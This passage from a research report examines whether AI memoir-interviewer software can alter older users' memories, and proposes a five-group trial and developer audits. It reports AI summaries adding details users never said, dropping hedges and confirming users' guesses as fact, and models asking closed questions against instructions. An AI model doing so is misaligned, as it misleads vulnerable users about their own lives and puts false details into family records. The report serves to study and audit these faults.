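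2. Find where the detail enters. She goes forward through the questions, summaries, drafts and notes in order of date. The shouting first appears in the summary of the first session, so the software added it. The other nurses appear earlier, in the system's question, and Ruth only supposed that they saw. If Ruth had mentioned shouting before the system did, the AI would not be the source, although the detail could still be wrong.

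3. Ask for free recall without the text. Some days after Ruth last looked at the book, her daughter says, "Tell me about your first morning on the ward," and records the answer without interrupting or hinting. Free recall usually produces accurate accounts, but no one has shown that it can filter out a detail someone has read many times. If Ruth says "shouted", she may be remembering the chapter. If she leaves it out, she may just be telling a shorter version. The most useful result would be something the system never mentioned, such as the office.

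4. Look for outside evidence. A letter home or a diary from 1973 would be best. Hospital records might confirm the ward and the date, though hardly anyone's tone of voice. A former colleague could help if she hasn't read the book and the daughter asks her an open question. Her memory is fifty years old too, so her agreement would support a detail without proving it.

5. Tell Ruth what the records show, and mark what is still uncertain. Her daughter could play her the few seconds of recording and say, "You said she 'had words' with you. The software changed it to 'shouted'. We don't know which is closer to what happened." This explains the error, as the most successful warnings and the debriefing did. Unlike the debriefing, it can't tell her whether the detail is false. It may change what Ruth believes without changing what she pictures. The family should then correct the stored notes and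 the digital text, and put a dated slip in the printed copies.

The beach story has to be handled slightly differently, because Michael introduced it and the recordings can't show which child got lost. His family could ask Jean, or look for a letter or holiday diary that names the child. If they find nothing and Ruth can still picture the woman selling ice creams, the book can say that Ruth has a memory of being lost on the beach, that it came to her after Michael told the story, and that Jean's children think their mother was the child who got lost.

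## How to test an AI interviewer for effects on memory

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that follows people through several sessions with an AI life-story interviewer and tests what they remember. The closest studies either stop after one session or measure something other than the user's memory.

### The closest studies

Meng, Que and colleagues (2026) tested a memoir chatbot with 20 older people in China diagnosed with cognitive impairment, in *Personalized Intelligent Chatbot Based on AI-Generated Content Assists Memoir Writing*. Half told a story for ten minutes with the chatbot's help, while the others had the same amount of prompting without the personalised content. The chatbot group's mood improved more, and psychiatrists rated their stories higher for coherence, richness of detail and individuality.

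The psychiatrists did not rate whether the details were true, and a false detail could make a story seem richer. The team removed the chatbot's sentences before the rating, but any detail that a person picked up from the chatbot and repeated would have stayed in. The chatbot switched to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions for people with more severe impairment, who may find it hardest to resist a suggestion. Meng and colleagues call for larger trials with several sessions.

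Rahman, Nasri and colleagues (2026), in *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind*, had 20 older adults try a voice companion that talks with them about their memories. After one session, their mood was better and they felt more connected to others. One man said that reminiscing with it was "almost like having a dream, but being awake while you do it". He was describing how vivid his memories felt, and the researchers had no way to check whether they were accurate.

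*MemUse* (2026) came closer to the conditions of a life-story service. People kept a diary by chatting with an AI over many sessions, and could read its summaries of earlier conversations before each new one. But the researchers tested the chatbot's memory, not the users'.

A single-session study could miss an effect that takes longer to appear. In both experiments by Hyman's team that Drouin and colleagues describe, no student reported the false childhood event until the second interview.

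### Finding out what happened

The main obstacle is that nobody has a full record of most people's lives. Even when a life is well documented, many claims about it can't be confirmed or ruled out. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) checked 366 short first-person stories that language models had written about her life. Another model compared the main scene of each story with her two memoirs, her published writing and talks, and other records. That model found support for 12 scenes and evidence against 19. The other 335 remained unproven, and Renze does not call them false.

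The models that wrote the stories had not interviewed Renze or seen her records, so these numbers don't show how often a life-story service would be wrong. Most of the supporting evidence came from her memoirs and a list of her anecdotes, which rely on her memory too. A scene could therefore match the record even if she had misremembered the event years ago.

Researchers have three main ways to get a better record.

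| Method | What researchers can check | Main drawback for life stories |
|---|---|---|
| Staged event | Almost any detail, if they film it | The event is recent and matters little to the participants |
| Diary or other record from the time | Whatever the person wrote down | Few people have one, and writing things down may strengthen the memory |
| Childhood event checked with a relative | Whether the event probably happened | Relatives forget, and seldom know the details |

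A staged event gives the most exact results. Sun and colleagues could count the children's errors because they knew what was in the video.

Diaries cover events from people's own lives. In 1986, Craig Barclay and Henry Wellman tested diarists on a mix of genuine and altered entries, and the diarists often accepted the altered ones as their own. Merckelbach, Wessel and Horselenberg (1997), in *The Accuracy of Autobiographical Memory*, repeated the experiment with ten volunteers who wrote down events of their choice for a week. In a surprise test four months later, the volunteers also often accepted altered entries, although nobody had interviewed them or suggested anything false in the meantime.

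Ten people are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the result shows why a trial needs a group that isn't interviewed. People's memories of their own lives change even without interviews, so researchers with no such group could blame the AI for errors it didn't cause.

People can also accept an altered entry without remembering the altered event. Conway, Collins and colleagues (1996) measured these separately in *Recollections of true and false autobiographical memories*. Two diarists recorded true and false events for five months. Seven months later, they judged which events were true and said whether they had the experience of remembering each one, only found it familiar, or neither.

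In the mall replication, Murphy and colleagues asked relatives to rate their confidence that the participant had never got lost in a shop as a child, and excluded anyone whose relative was unsure. One student recruited each family and another did the interviews, so the interviewer knew nothing about the participant's childhood. The team also asked relatives not to discuss the events with the participant until the study was over. This method would be harder to use with people of Ruth's age, whose parents have usually died. It also works better for checking whether a child got lost than whether a ward sister shouted.

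When no record exists, researchers can still compare a later account with the person's first one. In *Recognition accuracy for original and altered verbal memory reports in older adults* (2009), 33 older people judged original and altered versions of their own memory reports a year after giving them. Comparing accounts works for a memory of any age, but it shows only that an account has changed, not which version is right. In *That's not what you said the first time*, people whose answers changed more between two tests were less accurate about the things they reported both times (r = −0.76). Without a few extreme cases, the correlation was much weaker (r = −0.30), so a changed account is only a weak sign of error.

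### A trial with five groups

A trial could combine a staged event, which gives exact results, with participants' old memories, which are closer to what life-story services deal with. Nobody has run this trial.

The participants, mostly older adults, would take an hour-long guided tour of a small museum while the researchers filmed it. The same day, before any contact with the AI, each person would record a free account of the visit and of two memories from early adulthood. The researchers would then randomly assign people to five groups. Meng and colleagues instead used a non-random procedure that balanced their groups on four characteristics, but it can't be relied on to balance characteristics they didn't measure.

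Four of the groups would have one session a week for five weeks.

| Group | What happens in the sessions | Compare with | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interview | There are no sessions | | |
| Open questions | The AI asks only open questions | No interview | The effect of recalling the events with an AI |
| Questions and summaries | The AI also shows a summary after each session | Open questions | The effect of the summaries |
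| Full co-writing | The AI also drafts a chapter, which the person edits | Questions and summaries | The effect of working on the chapter |
| Human interviewer | A person asks only open questions | Open questions | The effect of who asks |

The researchers would plant two false details about the museum visit in each of the five summaries, ten in all. One might be that the guide wore a red scarf. If the AI made few mistakes of its own, a trial without planted details could miss the danger from mistakes that other systems make. The chapters in the co-writing group would repeat the planted details, so that group's results would reflect the extra repetition as well as the editing.

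Models have often asked closed questions despite their instructions, so the safest method for the open-questions group would be a fixed list of questions with neutral follow-ups such as "What happened next?" For the old memories, the list could borrow from the protocol that Duan and colleagues used, in which people imagine their life as a book and give each chapter a title. The researchers should use the same model throughout the trial and save every question, summary and draft.

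Researchers should not plant errors in participants' own memories, but they could study the errors the software makes. Suppose its account of Ruth's first morning includes ten details she never mentioned. Before she reads it, the researchers remove five of them, chosen at random, from the summary, the chapter and the notes the AI uses in later sessions. In the final test, they compare how often participants report the additions they saw with how often they report the ones that were removed. The second figure is the control rate. Ruth might say that the ward fell silent without having read it, because it's a natural thing to imagine.

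Participants would also see fewer errors with this method than if they bought the same service. The method needs no record of what happened in 1973, but it measures only whether the AI's additions enter people's accounts, and in rare cases an addition might be true.

### The final test

Two weeks after the last session, someone who doesn't know which group a participant was in would test them without letting them see any of the texts. The tester would first ask for a free account, then put neutral questions such as "What was the guide wearing?" Questions that mention a false detail should come last, because they are suggestions too. For each detail, the researchers would record five things:

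| Measure | How to ask |
|---|---|
| Details | "Tell me everything you remember about the visit." |
| Belief | "Do you think this happened, whether or not you remember it?" |
| Recollection | "Do you remember seeing it, does it only seem familiar, or neither?" |
| Confidence | "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" |
| Source | "Did you get this from the visit, a conversation, something you read, or are you not sure?" |

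The answers about belief and recollection help to separate the outcomes described at the start of this report. A participant's answer about source could reveal their group, since only some groups read anything. Participants should therefore answer that question last, on a form that the tester doesn't see. Afterwards, the tester could guess each participant's group. With five groups of equal size, guessing correctly much more than a fifth of the time would suggest that participants had revealed their groups.

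Life-story books last for years, so a second test after six months would be useful. Zindulka and colleagues tested people after about a week and say it is unclear how a longer gap would affect memory for what the AI contributed. Ideally, different participants would take the later test, because taking an earlier test can make the false details familiar, as may have happened in the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues.

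### How many people the trial needs

Suppose people who have not seen the false details report 10% of them anyway, and researchers want to detect a rise to 20%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it exists (the trial's power). By a standard formula for comparing two percentages, they need about 199 independent answers per group.

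Ten answers from one person are not independent. Someone who trusts the summary about the scarf will probably trust it about other things. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the researchers have to multiply the number of answers by:

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

They then divide by ten, because each person gives ten answers:

199 × 2.8 ÷ 10 ≈ 56 people per group

Testing more details per person would help only a little. With 20 details each, the multiplier rises to 4.8 and the trial still needs 48 people per group. The correlation matters more. If it is 0.4, the trial needs 92 people per group, so the researchers should estimate the correlation in a pilot study first.

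Some participants will also drop out. If 20% do, the researchers have to recruit 56 ÷ 0.8 = 70 people per group, or 350 in all. The table shows how these numbers change under other assumptions, all with ten details per person and a correlation of 0.2.

| What the trial should detect | Independent answers per group | People who finish, per group | People to recruit, per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rise from 10% to 20% | 199 | 56 | 70 |
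| The same, with a stricter threshold for four comparisons | 283 | 80 | 100 |
| A rise from 20% to 30% | 294 | 83 | 104 |
| A rise from 10% to 15% | 686 | 193 | 242 |

The stricter threshold is sensible because the trial makes four comparisons between groups, and each adds to the chance of a false positive. The 10% control rate may also be too low. It is close to the rate in the robbery experiment just after the video, but the rate in that experiment had risen to about 20% a week later. A single step, such as adding a chapter to the summaries, might make a difference of only five percentage points, which a trial with 70 people per group would probably miss. A trial of that size could detect large effects, but a null result would not rule out smaller ones.

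Recruiting extra people keeps the sample large enough but doesn't remove the bias that dropout can cause. People who notice errors in their chapters may get annoyed and leave, and the co-writing group would then contain a larger share of people who are less likely to notice errors. The researchers should invite everyone to the final test, including people who stopped the sessions early, and analyse them in the group they were first assigned to.

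### Planting errors in someone's life story

People who have taken part in false-memory experiments don't seem to mind much. *How do participants feel about the ethics of rich false memory studies?* (Murphy, Maher and colleagues, 2023) followed up 175 participants and relatives from the mall replication. They were generally very positive, and the vast majority said they would still have taken part if they had known the study's true purpose. But people who resented the deception may have been less willing to answer, and none of those surveyed had been writing their life stories for their families as part of the study.

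Opinions are more divided about planting false memories outside the laboratory. In *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories*, Nash, Berkowitz and Roche (2016) asked people in Britain and the United States about an imaginary therapy that planted false memories to encourage healthy habits, and respondents disagreed sharply about it.

Greene, De Saint Laurent and colleagues point out in *Best Practices for Ethical Conduct of Misinformation Research* that researchers must consider both the immediate and long-term consequences of exposing people to false claims. People could still be reading an error in a life story after the person who told it has died. This is the main reason to plant errors only in the account of the museum visit, where a false memory of a scarf would do little harm. The researchers should keep that account out of any book the participants take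 home and mark what the software added to the rest of their stories.

Researchers can't warn participants about the planted errors beforehand, because a warning might reduce the effect they want to measure. The consent form could instead say that the researchers will withhold some information until the end. They should then tell every participant which details were false and give them a written list. People with dementia should not take part in this version of the trial, since they might forget the correction but remember the false detail.

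### What a developer can check without users

A developer can use transcripts to count the things that experiments have linked to false memories, though transcripts can't show whether a system changes people's memories. Simulated users make this cheaper. Ivey and colleagues gave each simulated user a short personal description and 200 memories written by a language model. When the interviewer asks a question, the software retrieves the five most relevant memories, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and a model writes the answer.

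A developer could build a simulated Ruth in the same way and compare every sentence of her chapter with her stored memories, which nobody can do for the real Ruth. But the interviewer's questions don't change those stored memories, so the simulation can't show how the questions would affect a real person's memory. Simulated users may also be too quick to object. In the study by Ivey and colleagues, they told the interviewer outright that a question made them uncomfortable more often than real people did.

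The developer should sort the questions from complete interviews of the usual length into open, directive, closed and leading, and check each question against everything the user had said up to that point.

**Unsupported details.** Talaei and colleagues found that 96.4% to 99.9% of claims were supported across three language models and two systems. The share varied, so developers should repeat the audit whenever they change the model. They should also count added emotions and dropped hedges separately, because a general check may miss them.

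Simple categories work best. Two other language models each rechecked 60 of Renze's stories. They agreed with the original model's verdict on whether the records supported the scene in 95% and 98% of cases, but on which of four categories the scene belonged to in only 63% and 82%. The first pair of figures overstates the method's reliability, because raters who reject nearly everything will nearly always agree. Still, an audit should start with a yes-or-no question: did the user say this? The auditor should have to quote the words that support each "yes".

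This check is still necessary when a model is told to stick to the evidence. When Renze gave GPT-5.4 excerpts from her records and told it to use only confirmed material, the rater found support for just 10 of 60 scenes, compared with none of 60 without the excerpts.

**Confirmations.** *OP-Bench* (2026) tests chatbots with questions about memories the user never shared, opening with phrases such as "Do you remember...". A simulated Ruth could ask, "Do you remember what I told you about the fire?" The system should reply that it has no record of one. To test how it handles guesses, she could say things like "I suppose they saw", and the developer could calculate:

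confirmation rate = (guesses the system confirms ÷ guesses the user makes) × 100

The developer should run many such tests, because a small number can miss a rare fault. If the system confirms none of 100 guesses, the true rate of confirmation could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, if someone made 200 guesses over a year of sessions, the system would confirm about six of them as facts.
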